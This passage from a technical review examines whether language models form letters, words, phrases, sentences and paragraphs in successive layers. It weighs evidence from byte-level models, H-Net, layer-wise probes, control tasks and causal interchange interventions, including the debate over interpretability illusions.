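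$$\hat h_i = h_i + \Delta_{j(i)}$$

Here $h_i$ is the state of byte $i$ before the pooled layers, $j(i)$ is the latest span complete at that byte, and $\Delta$ is the change the pooled layers made to that span's state. The researchers did not retrain the model.

Pooling early layers hurt performance considerably, but performance recovered when the pooled range started at around layer 17 or later. Pooling layers 21 to 27, a quarter of the model, left performance close to normal on a range of tasks, including CUTE, which tests spelling and operations such as swapping letters. A model with ordinary tokens lost much of its performance when almost any range of layers was pooled.

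This suggests that the late layers can process a prompt in units larger than a letter. It is weaker evidence that they normally do so, or that the units are words. The equation keeps every byte's earlier state, so information about single letters bypasses the pooled layers and reaches the final layer. Wang and colleagues also pooled only the prompt, leaving each newly generated byte separate. They describe no control in which the prompt skips layers 21 to 27. If skipping them did equally little harm, the pooling result would show only that these layers matter little for processing the prompt.

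The model's design groups neighbouring bytes in two other ways. Each Gated DeltaNet layer contains a convolution 16 bytes wide, compared with four tokens in the ordinary model, so even the first layer can combine about three short words. During the first 30% of training, the byte model received averages of four neighbouring bytes and learned to predict the next four as a group, which may have made it unusually tolerant of averaging.

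The ordinary model in the comparison had no such training, and its test was harder. Its tokens average about 4.6 bytes, so pooling four of them merges roughly 18 bytes, or about three words. The difference between the two models is therefore weak evidence on whether byte models are special. A closer comparison would pool the same length of text in both.

Even if the late layers do work with words, their tolerance for pooling does not show at which layer those words form. The experiment would produce the same result whether a word was complete at layer 3 and remained so up to layer 21, or its parts were still coming together at layer 16. Probing for words at every layer of a byte model without the hashed sequences and wide convolutions would give better evidence about order. Shifting the spans by two bytes would also show whether it matters where they begin and end.

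### Learned boundaries

Some networks have the levels built in and learn during training where the boundaries go. The best-known is H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*. A small encoder first processes every byte. The model then selects some positions as boundaries and passes only the encoder's states at those positions to a large main network. A decoder combines the main network's output with the encoder's byte states to predict the next byte.

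H-Net chooses boundaries by comparing neighbouring states:

$$p_t = \tfrac12\big(1 - \cos(q_t, k_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $q_t$ and $k_{t-1}$ are learned transformations of the encoder's states at the current and previous bytes. The value of $p_t$ is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The model places a boundary wherever $p_t$ is at least 0.5. It is trained without labels for where words begin, but an extra term in the training objective pushes the average chunk length towards a value the designers choose.

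In Hwang and colleagues' example text, an H-Net with one such stage placed most of its boundaries at spaces. They also built a two-stage version, whose second stage works on the chunks from the first. The first stage placed boundaries at spaces and after the first few letters of words. The second produced whole words, list markers such as "(ii)" and short groups such as "the backbone" and "such as". When the researchers removed the spaces from the example, the model still often separated the words, so it had learned more than just to react to the space character.

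The second stage did not produce sentences, but its target chunk length made them unlikely. The designers set a target of three units per chunk at each stage, or nine bytes per chunk after both. The chunks that reached the main network averaged about seven bytes, only slightly more than an English word with its space, while a 12-word sentence has roughly 70 bytes. This result does not settle whether a further stage with a longer target would produce sentences.

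The model's prediction error indicates how useful these units are. Hwang and colleagues measured it in bits per byte, where lower is better, for models that used the same amount of computation. Placing boundaries between words helped, since cutting the text at spaces gave 0.755 and cutting it every six bytes gave 0.780. Learning the boundaries also gave 0.755, so it had no advantage over using spaces. The two-stage version reached 0.743. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, a larger two-stage version had a clearer advantage, at 0.703 against 0.748 for the rule for spaces.

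The evidence about where boundaries fall comes mainly from looking at examples. Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *SOMBRERO*, proposed a numerical measure based on surprisal, which is high when a model gave the actual next byte a low probability:

$$B = \frac{\text{average surprisal of the next byte at boundaries}}{\text{average surprisal of the next byte at all positions}}$$

A value of 1 means the boundaries are unrelated to difficulty. Boundaries at spaces should score higher, because the first letter of a new word is harder to predict than most of the letters after it. But a one-billion-parameter H-Net trained on English, German, code and mathematics scored only 1.19, while a version with about twice as many parameters scored 2.0.

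H-Net may still find word edges despite its low score, because the measure does not refer to words and a boundary one letter too late would lower it. But the score is a reason not to generalise from a few neat English examples. Neitemeier and colleagues also trained a modified model, SOMBRERO, to place boundaries before bytes that are hard to predict. At the larger size, it scored 3.1 on their measure but predicted text no better than H-Net, with 0.6128 bits per byte against 0.6126. Large models seem to predict text about equally well even when the boundaries fall in considerably different places.

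H-Net's encoder comes before its main network by design, and the main network has to use the chunk states because it receives nothing else. The model therefore shows that a network can learn word-like boundaries without being taught them and predict well from the resulting units, but it cannot show that an ordinary transformer forms words before larger units.

### Letters in the later layers

If letters mattered only for building words, a model could stop processing them once the words were complete. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, tested a version of this idea by training byte models with some word-level layers, which updated only the states at the spaces between words and carried all other states forward unchanged.

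They varied whether the word-level layers came early, in the middle or late, always with at least one byte-level layer at each end. After general training on English text, they trained each model further on CUTE tasks, either alone or as 1% of a mixture with ordinary text. The table below shows the models' CUTE scores as percentages. Half of the layers in every model except the first are word-level.

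| Word-level layers | 12 layers, CUTE only | 12 layers, mixed | 24 layers, CUTE only | 24 layers, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 31.2 | 97.5 | 55.8 |
| Early | 78.5 | 23.0 | 96.3 | 30.5 |
| Middle | 37.8 | 15.1 | 94.3 | 40.7 |
| Late | 16.6 | 27.4 | 91.7 | 51.2 |
| Alternating | 10.2 | 15.2 | 95.9 | 43.1 |

The model without word-level layers did best in every column. In the smaller models trained only on CUTE, word-level layers did far more harm when placed late than when placed early, which suggests that the late layers of the all-byte model still work with letters. After mixed training, however, late word-level layers did the least harm at both sizes. How much the later layers rely on letters therefore depends on the model's size and training. The 24-layer result after mixed training also fits Wang's finding that pooling in late layers does little harm even on CUTE.

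Edman and Fraser then tested the two parts of each layer, attention and the feed-forward network, separately. A 12-layer model with ten word-level layers scored zero on CUTE after training on CUTE alone. Letting attention in those ten layers work on bytes raised the score to 64%, while doing the same for the feed-forward networks raised it to only 1.4%. For these tasks, moving information between individual letters mattered much more than further processing at each letter.

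These results count against a strict version of the order claim, in which early layers finish processing letters and later layers handle only larger units. They do not show that words form late, since a model can keep letter information after it has built the words. The tasks were also designed to require letter information. On three general tests of language ability, the 12-layer models with word-level layers averaged between 38% and 41%, close to the 41% of the model without them.

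## Phrases, sentences and paragraphs

A language model's input table often contains a vector for a whole word, which researchers can compare with a hidden state. The table has no vectors for phrases, sentences or paragraphs, so researchers mostly look for these with probes. To study the order in which they appear, researchers keep the model fixed, train a separate probe on each layer's states, and note which layer gives the highest accuracy for each property. If properties of phrases peak in layer 4 and properties of sentences in layer 8, the natural conclusion is that the model builds phrases first.

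That conclusion depends on two assumptions, both of which can fail: that the chosen properties correspond to constituents of different sizes, and that each property is easiest to read in the layer that computes it.

### The classical pipeline in BERT

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reports the best-known result of this kind. Older language software worked as a pipeline, in which one program labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones worked out parts of its meaning. The paper tested whether BERT's layers follow the same sequence, using probes that predicted a label from the states for one or two stretches of text. For "Anna" and "bought" in the boat text, for example, the correct label would identify Anna as the buyer.

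To locate a task, they gave the probe all the layers up to layer $\ell$ and measured how much its score rose with each layer they added. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the rise from layer $\ell$, the task's expected layer is

$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

If layer 1 adds 6 points, layer 2 adds 3 and layer 3 adds 1, the expected layer is (1 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1)/10, or 1.5.

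Parts of speech came lowest, followed by parsing, the recognition of names, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference, which links expressions for the same thing, such as "boat" and "it". This is evidence of an order among kinds of linguistic analysis, but it matches the order claim only loosely, because the tasks do not deal with steadily larger constituents. Names came after parsing, although a name is usually shorter than the clauses that parsing covers. Coreference can cross sentences, but it links two short expressions and does not require a state that represents the whole passage.

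Distance alone could also produce a fixed order of tasks. Suppose BERT worked out every relation between adjacent words in layer 2 and every relation across ten words in layer 8, whatever the task. A task in which 90% of the relations are between adjacent words would have an average layer of 2.6, and a task with equal numbers of both would have an average of 5. This difference would reflect only how far apart the related words are. Comparing the tasks at matched distances would test whether their order depends on anything else.

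Individual sentences did not always follow the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probes identified Toronto as the target of the action by layer 2 or 3, but changed its type from a place to an organisation, the sports team, only between layers 3 and 7. In a sentence beginning "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the part of speech of "today" changed in layers 3 to 5, its type changed from a date to an organisation in layers 4 and 5, and a new semantic role appeared in layers 6 to 9. Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT can use higher-level information to revise low-level decisions, which a strict pipeline can't do.

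### A syntax tree in the distances between words

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the tree of a whole sentence at once. They used dependency trees, which link words directly to each other and have no separate points for phrases. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an introduction to the method, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store", the word just before "was", is four links from it.

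The probe consists of a single matrix $B$, which the researchers train so that

$$d(w_i, w_j) \approx \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of links between two words in the tree, and $h_i$ and $h_j$ are their hidden states. The matrix keeps the directions that carry information about the tree and discards the rest. Squaring the distance lets the vectors match a tree exactly. If every link has length 1 and points in a direction perpendicular to all the others, two words four links apart are at a distance of 2, which squared is 4. The researchers recover the tree by joining all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total length.

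Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for BERT and for ELMo, a 2018 model with two recurrent layers, but not for their baselines. According to Oliver's Notes, the probe recovered 79.8% of the links, ignoring their direction, from layer 7 of the smaller BERT and 82.5% from layer 15 of the larger one.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* also gives examples in which more and more plural nouns separate a singular subject from its verb. The probe still placed the subject and verb close together, even when the verb was wrongly plural, so it was not just matching singular with singular. But it made mistakes that an ordinary parser would never make, such as linking "the" to a verb.

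The result is good evidence that the states contain much of a sentence's structure. There need not be a separate state for each phrase, because the tree lies in the relations between word states. "The old boat" would appear as "boat" with two words attached to it. The same layer yields both short links inside phrases and long links across a clause, which does not suggest separate layers for phrases and sentences. The overall score could still hide a difference, since short links might become readable a few layers before long ones. Scoring links of different lengths separately at each layer would test the order more directly.

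### Later tests of the order

The pipeline looked less clear-cut when researchers changed the language or the method. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) probed a Dutch model and a multilingual one, and found that even for part-of-speech tagging alone, the information was spread over different parts of the network. The paper suggests that combining layers may be more useful than picking the best one.

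*Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a conventional probe on GPT-2 and found the same order as Tenney and colleagues. It also used a different method, which identified the attention heads essential for each task. By that measure, semantic roles, constituents and coreference all came lower in the network than parts of speech. Because the two methods gave different orders for the same model, at least one order must partly reflect the method.

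Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence for a pipeline in BERT in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, using a probe that also accounts for token positions, training rounds and random seeds. They found stronger regularities than those linked to layers and concluded that the pipeline-like separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". They accept that BERT's structure has a linguistic basis, but doubt that depth is the best way to explain it.

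Newer models retain some information about words at every depth, so a layer does not drop all of it when it begins to deal with larger units. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) covers 25 models, from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B, in six languages. Linear probes could read inflection, such as whether a noun is plural, throughout the network. Word identity was prominent in early layers and then weakened. The study did not test phrases or sentences, so it doesn't show what, if anything, takes the place of word identity.

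*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) is the broadest survey, a systematic review of 337 articles on syntax in transformers. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information, though the reviewers note that researchers tend to publish positive results. In the 56 studies that reported where probes worked best, it was most often in the middle layers. Those studies typically describe syntax as weaker in other layers, not absent, and they disagree about where the middle layers end and the upper ones begin.

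A peak for syntax in the middle layers does not show that phrases come before sentences, because syntax covers both. The evidence also comes largely from one family of models, since BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results in the review.

The review also compares probing results with models' scores on a standard English test. Models typically scored above 85% on agreement, such as between subject and verb, but they scored below 75% on several other phenomena, including which noun a word like "herself" can refer to. Studies with probes, however, reported success about equally often whatever the phenomenon. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further evidence that a successful probe does not reliably measure how good a representation is or whether the model uses it.

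### When the probe learns the task

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn to solve a task instead of finding the answer in the hidden state. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to detect this. Its control task for parts of speech randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. "Boat" might always be tagged as an adverb and "leaked" as a number. The language model cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

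The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang obtained these results for ELMo, with accuracy in per cent and selectivity in percentage points.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

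On layer 1, the more complex probe scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real tags. But it can memorise random tags almost as well as it predicts real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, interprets low selectivity in the same way. It says that a probe with low selectivity may have relied on irrelevant features, but that this does not show the property is missing from the state.

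The linear probe on layer 1 is 0.6 points more accurate than the one on layer 2, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from layer 1, and the word alone is a strong clue to its part of speech, as with "boat", which is nearly always a noun.

Selectivity is itself a biased way to compare layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that information about word identity weakens with depth in many models. This makes the random tags harder to memorise from deeper layers, so selectivity could rise with depth even if the syntactic information stayed the same. Reporting both accuracies, not just their difference, at least makes this visible.

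A random tag for each word is also the wrong control for many properties of sentences. A probe for questions might only detect "who" or "why", so a better control would be statements that contain those words. A probe for complex sentences might only detect length, so it would be better to compare them with simple sentences of the same length.

### Items, relations and analogies in Llama

*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) probes two of Meta's Llama models layer by layer. Bogdan gave the smaller one, the 28-layer Llama 3.2-3B, very short texts and trained probes to predict properties that depend on one, two or four items.

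For single items, the texts were phrases like "An apple", each naming one of 300 objects, and the probes predicted 20 features, such as whether the object is edible. Accuracy was highest in layers 2 to 7, then fell, and rose again in the final layers, perhaps because those layers prepare the prediction of the next word.

Relations between two items were easiest to read in layers 8 to 12. In one test, each text named an animal and a food, and the probe predicted whether the animal would eat the food. Bogdan trained the probe on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the other way round. Memorising the foods would not have helped, because herbivores eat plants and carnivores don't. In two other tests, the probes predicted how likely an object was to appear in a scene and whether two objects were related.

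The texts for four items were analogies like "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". In the hard version of the test, Bogdan swapped the last two items to make the analogy invalid. The items in each pair still belong together, so you can find the mistake only by comparing the pairs. Analogies were easiest to read in layers 10 to 15, which overlap with the layers for relations.

The sequence of peaks resembles the common account, but semantic complexity is not the same as constituent size. "An apple" and "a leaf and a deer" are both noun phrases, and the analogies are not complete sentences. A short sentence like "Anna slept" may express something simpler than a long phrase. The texts also became longer as the properties became more complex, so the experiments cannot separate the effects of length and complexity. *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024) found a similar progression in Gemma,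 Llama and Qwen models, where answers to simpler tasks were readable in shallow layers and answers to more complex ones in deeper layers. It also ordered its tasks by complexity, not constituent size.

One of Bogdan's comparisons suggests that the layer where accuracy peaks also depends on where in the text the probe reads. An easy version of the analogy test swaps the second and fourth items, giving "a seed and a chicken, an egg and a tree", so a single pair is enough to reveal the mistake. Accuracy peaked around layer 10 when the probe read the state at the second item. The peak came slightly later, about as late as in the hard version, when the probe read the state at the fourth item. Some of the apparent delay for analogies may therefore come from reading later in the text rather than from comparing four items.

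The larger model, Llama 3.3-70B, has 80 layers and did not show the same progression. Relations and analogies both peaked twice, first in layers 12 to 16 and again in layers 25 to 33. The same double peak appeared in Qwen 2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5. Bogdan speculates that there may be two hierarchies, one for roughly a sentence and one for the wider context, or that the model may update its early results with information from the whole text.

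### Why the peak can be in the wrong layer

Bogdan's experiments with longer texts illustrate why a property can be easiest to read long after the model has computed it. Bogdan added the same filler of about a hundred words after each short text and trained the probes on the state at the filler's last word, "explore". The probes could still detect, for example, whether the two items at the start were related. In the small model, the probes worked best at consistently deeper layers than they did without the filler. In the large model, this information was strongest in the hidden states around layer 35.

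The relation itself had not changed. In the small model, it was already readable in layers 8 to 12 at the second item, so attention probably carried the result from there to "explore". A researcher who probed only the last word would find a late peak and might conclude that the model works out relations between items in its late layers.

A probe's score can also peak in a late layer when most of the information was available much earlier. For example, a probe for phrase type might score 50% in layer 1, 90% in layer 3 and 92% in layer 9. Residual connections make such plateaus likely because they carry earlier results forward. The small rise at the end may only mean that some unrelated information has faded and no longer interferes with the probe. The expected layer that Tenney and colleagues calculated is less sensitive to late peaks because it depends on where the score rises rather than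 where it is highest.

Even the first rise in probe accuracy does not show exactly which layer computes a property. An earlier layer may already contain the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read, and a later layer may only rearrange it. For some properties, such as the part of speech of an unambiguous word, the layers may have hardly anything to compute, because the input vector already contains the answer.

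High probe accuracy also doesn't identify the layer that most influences the output. *Model Internal Sleuthing* compared probes with steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a hidden state to change what the model does. In models that strongly compress their states in the middle layers, steering worked less well in those layers, although probe accuracy remained high.

### Sentence ends and paragraph breaks

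Models trained on artificial grammars store information about a constituent near its end, and some language models seem to summarise a clause's sentiment at its comma. So full stops and paragraph breaks are natural places to look for summaries of the text before them.

These places are useful for probing because the token is the same in every text. A probe cannot get the answer from the token itself, as it can with "boat", so anything it decodes about the content must come from earlier text. But to show that the model stores a summary *at* the break, the probe also has to do better there than at neighbouring tokens. Otherwise the break may only contain the same traces of recent text as any other position.

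Bogdan's filler texts are about as long as a paragraph, and "explore" has the same advantage as a full stop because it ends every text. The probes succeeded, which supports reach, since a state about a hundred words later still depended on the opening. This does not show that the state represented a paragraph, because the texts differed only in their opening words and the probes predicted properties of those words. They could have succeeded even if the state only kept a running average of earlier states. Bogdan similarly notes that deep layers may compress a long stretch of text without any real abstraction. The texts also contained no paragraph break, so they cannot show whether a break matters.

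A paragraph is harder to identify than a word or phrase, because words have dictionary entries and phrases have grammatical types, but there is no agreed list of paragraphs. Researchers have to use a substitute, such as the paragraph's topic, its position in the document or its purpose in an argument. A probe can predict topic or position with high accuracy even if the model has no representation of paragraphs.

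Position is the simpler problem. If every paragraph is about 100 words long, a probe can distinguish the first, second and third using only the number of words before each state. Topic is a problem when a probe is used to classify whether two states come from the same paragraph. Sentences in one paragraph usually share a topic, so similar vocabulary could be enough for a correct classification.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses the position problem in another setting. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers patch them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, so a probe can predict the labels only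 from position. The other control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which removes the link between each state and its label but keeps the success rate at that position.

The study scored each probe by how often it ranked a successful state above an unsuccessful one, where guessing gives 0.5. All 50 real probes did better than their shuffled controls, so they detected something beyond position. The average gain was 0.284 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.263 for a slightly smaller Qwen model.

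The same approach would work for paragraphs. To test whether a state marks the end of a paragraph, researchers could collect many texts in which word 100 ends a paragraph and many in which it ends only a sentence, then shuffle these labels for the control. All the states would come from the same position, so position could not help the probe. The texts would also need matched punctuation, because otherwise a probe could be right every time just by detecting a line break.

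To control for topic, the texts could include paragraphs that share a topic but make different points, such as one arguing that the old boat is a wreck and another that it is a bargain. Some paragraphs could also change topic partway through. Testing for invariance would require several versions of each paragraph with different wording. If the states for two versions of the same argument were more alike than the states for two different arguments about the boat, topic alone could not explain the difference.

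The existing experiments at this scale do not meet these conditions. Skrill and Norman-Haignere did not control for topic when they tested paragraph ends. Xiang altered paragraph numbers, which separates a boundary from topic, but measured attention rather than whether a state identifies the paragraph. Bogdan used filler to keep the reading position nearly constant, but the opening items were the only difference in content. None of these studies separates a paragraph's identity from its topic, so they cannot show that language models have a paragraph level above the sentence.

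## Intervening on a constituent

Probes cannot show whether a model uses a constituent's state. To test this, researchers change the state and observe the output. Such tests are still uncommon: only 19% of the work that Graichen and colleagues reviewed used interventions. In the most demanding tests, researchers use a tree to predict a specific new output, then check whether the model produces it.

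*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why probes are not enough with a tiny network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One hidden unit holds $x+y$, a second holds $z$ and a third holds the total, but only the third is connected to the output. A probe can read $x+y$ perfectly from the first unit, even though changing that unit does not affect the output.

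### Swapping one node of a tree

In Geiger and colleagues' method, researchers first write down a hypothesis as a small causal model, such as a tree in which each node computes its value from the nodes below it. They then choose a location in the network for each node. Finally, they run the network on one text (the base) but replace the state at one location with the state from another text (the source). This replacement, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching with a predicted result, because the same swap in the tree determines what the output should be.

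If $T$ is the tree's output and $M$ the network's, the test for a node $N$ at location $L$ is

$$T^{N \leftarrow s}(b) = M^{L \leftarrow s}(b)$$

for every base $b$ and source $s$. When this holds for all the nodes, the tree is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that changing a node in the tree has the same effect as changing the matching state in the network.

A tree with a word node and a phrase node could explain how a model chooses between "is" and "are". The word node holds whether the first noun is singular or plural. The phrase node holds the same information for the whole subject, which is plural if it contains "and" and otherwise matches the word node. In a left-to-right model, the word node might correspond to the state at "boat" in an early layer, and the phrase node to the state at "ferry" in a later one. The tree predicts these outputs.

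| Base | Source | No swap | Word node swapped | Phrase node swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boat by the ferry | the boats by the ferry | is | are | are |
| the boat by the ferry | the boat and the ferry | is | is | are |
| the boat and the ferry | the boat by the ferry | are | are | is |
| the boats by the ferry | the boat and the ferry | are | is | are |

In the last row, both texts lead to "are", but swapping the word node should produce "is", because it puts a singular noun into a phrase without "and". This row is the most revealing because a model that merely copied the source's answer would produce "are" instead.

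Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps for which the network's output matches the tree's prediction (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*). If the state at "ferry" held only the number of the first noun, swapping it would give the outputs in the word column. These match the phrase column in one of four rows, so the accuracy for the phrase node would be 25%.

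A swap that did nothing would still score 50% for the word node, because the tree predicts no change in the second and third rows. Researchers therefore need to report a separate score for the swaps that should change the output. They can also test invariance by exchanging synonyms in the sources, since differently worded phrases with the same number should have the same effect.

### A noun phrase in BERT

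Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from templates with quantifiers, negation and adjectives, such as "every baker eats no bread". A tree gives the correct answer by comparing corresponding words, then corresponding phrases, then the whole sentences. BERT was right on 88.5% of the test examples, compared with 46.3% for a long short-term memory network.

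One node of the tree holds the relation between the two sentences' object phrases, for example that one is more specific than the other. To find this node in the network, the researchers swapped states at many layers and positions, using all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples. They looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap between two members gave the predicted answer. The best location was in layer 4, at the adjective in the first sentence's object phrase.

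Probes could read the same relation from nearly every location the researchers examined, and correcting for selectivity made little difference, but swaps worked at only a few of those locations. So for this phrase, a map of probe accuracy would have greatly overstated how widely BERT used the information.

This is direct evidence that a network can hold a phrase-level value in a middle layer and use it, at least on the subset of examples where the swaps succeeded. But the value represents how two phrases are related, not which phrase either one is. Geiger and colleagues also taught the model the intermediate levels of the tree directly, by training it on the correct relations for smaller pairs of phrases. Ordinary language modelling does not do this, and without these extra examples the model's test accuracy fell to 54.5%.

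### Syntactic variables in language models

Swapping an entire hidden state also moves information that has nothing to do with the node. Distributed alignment search, a refinement of the method, swaps only one direction within the state:

$$h' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the states from the base and the source, and $v$ is a vector of length 1. The new state $h'$ has the source's value along $v$ and is otherwise the same as $h_b$. The researchers train $v$ so that the swap produces the output they expect, then test $v$ on new texts.

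In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used this method on four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. Across fifteen languages, they looked for directions that control whether a verb is singular or plural, whether a pronoun is "he" or "she", and whether a verb still needs an object after it, which "saw" does not in "I know what she saw". A direction trained in one language also worked in others, significantly better than on control tasks. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar.

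The position where swaps worked also changed with depth. In early layers, swaps worked at early words, such as the subject noun. In middle layers they worked at the words in between, and in late layers at the last word before the prediction. That last position is partly unavoidable, because the model has to make its prediction from it. The results show that the models use a grammatical variable and pass it along, but not that they build a phrase, because in "The man near the cabinet" the number that the verb needs is already present at "man".

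Such a variable may not be fully abstract either. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes a "lexical boost" in earlier experiments, where swaps had a stronger effect when both sentences had animate subjects or both had inanimate ones. If the variable were fully abstract, the effect would not depend on animacy.

Attention patterns are a poor substitute for intervention tests. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) intervened on four attention heads that link verbs to their subjects. This affected the model's syntactic predictions significantly more than intervening on random heads did, but on only one of the study's two measures.

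### Moving a phrase

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, come closer to editing a constituent. They approximate each hidden state as a sum of words tied to grammatical positions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i W(f_i \otimes r_i)$$

The vector $f_i$ stands for a word and $r_i$ for its position, such as "adjective of the object". The operation $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and $W$ and $b$ convert the result into a hidden state. The researchers turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists" by subtracting the term for "polite" as the object's adjective and adding one for "polite" as the subject's adjective.

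They tested this on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with tasks such as changing a sentence from the past to the present tense. An edit succeeded if the model answered as though it had read the edited sentence. Across 31 types of edit, covering arithmetic, logic and code as well as language, the average success rate was 90.3%. Edits that moved a modifier from the object to the subject succeeded 98.0% of the time for adjectives, 95.8% for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases. Some of the relative-clause edits also required the model to change the verb inside the clause from singular to plural, and it did.

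Edits that followed word order but ignored sentence structure had low success rates, which is strong evidence that a recent language model uses grammatical structure, not just word order. But moving a relative clause meant editing many word-and-position terms, not one state for the whole clause. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses the relations that make up a phrase, but not whether the phrase has a state of its own.

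McCoy and colleagues also examined the states at full stops in seven language models. A decoder reconstructed the whole preceding sentence from one such state, perfectly every time for simple sentences and usually more than half the time for complex ones. Word positions counted from both ends of the sentence described these states best, and grammatical positions did considerably worse. The state at the full stop therefore holds a lot of information about the sentence, but mainly its words in order, which is the opposite of invariance. Because the decoder was a newly trained network, its success does not show that the language models use the state in this way.

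### When a patch opens its own path

A successful swap may not reveal the route that a model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

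Suppose the base has $x=1$ and the source has $x=5$. Swapping the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But swapping along an equal mixture of the first two units does the same. The two texts differ in the first unit, and the swap splits that difference equally between the two units, changing them from 1 and 0 to 3 and 2. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$ because the swap activates a path that the network never uses on its own.

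Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the smallest GPT-2. In their example, a sentence mentions Mary and John, then stops just before naming the person John hands some milk to. The model should continue with "Mary". The researchers trained directions to control which of the two names the model prefers, and measured how much of its preference for the correct name each swap removed. A removal of 100% means the preference is gone, and anything higher means the model favours the wrong name on average.

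| State swapped in layer 8 | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All units of the feed-forward network (MLP) | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction within the MLP removed almost half the preference, although swapping the entire MLP had no useful effect. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the part of it that cannot influence the output was removed, as one would expect if the swap had activated a dormant path. The direction in the hidden state kept much more of its effect in the same test, and further experiments supported its role in the model's normal computation.

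Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They consider an accuracy of 4.2% a failure to find anything, and report accuracies around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded measure because several components may each supply part of a signal, so a component's contribution can be real without flipping the answer by itself.

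Wu and colleagues also argue that Makelov's test would reject the correct direction in the copying network. When they remove the part of the third unit's direction that cannot affect the output, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5 because the remaining vector is shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect, but rescaling does the same for the misleading mixture, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their toy example, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the directions' roles.

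The GPT-2 result does not depend on the toy example. A sensible check for a constituent is to swap the whole component as well as the chosen direction. If only swapping the direction works, the result is suspect. Boguraev and colleagues searched for directions in the hidden state that all components share, and Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely there.

### A map that can fit any algorithm

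A direction is a very simple way to match a state to a node. One could instead train a flexible non-linear map, in case the network stores the node's value in a complicated form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map is unrestricted, almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different hidden states and that suitable hidden states can produce every output.

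Under these conditions, the map itself can identify the input from the hidden state, calculate the value the tree requires, and choose a new hidden state that leads to the required output. With a sufficiently flexible map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary-and-John task in language models with *random* weights. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that could not do the task.

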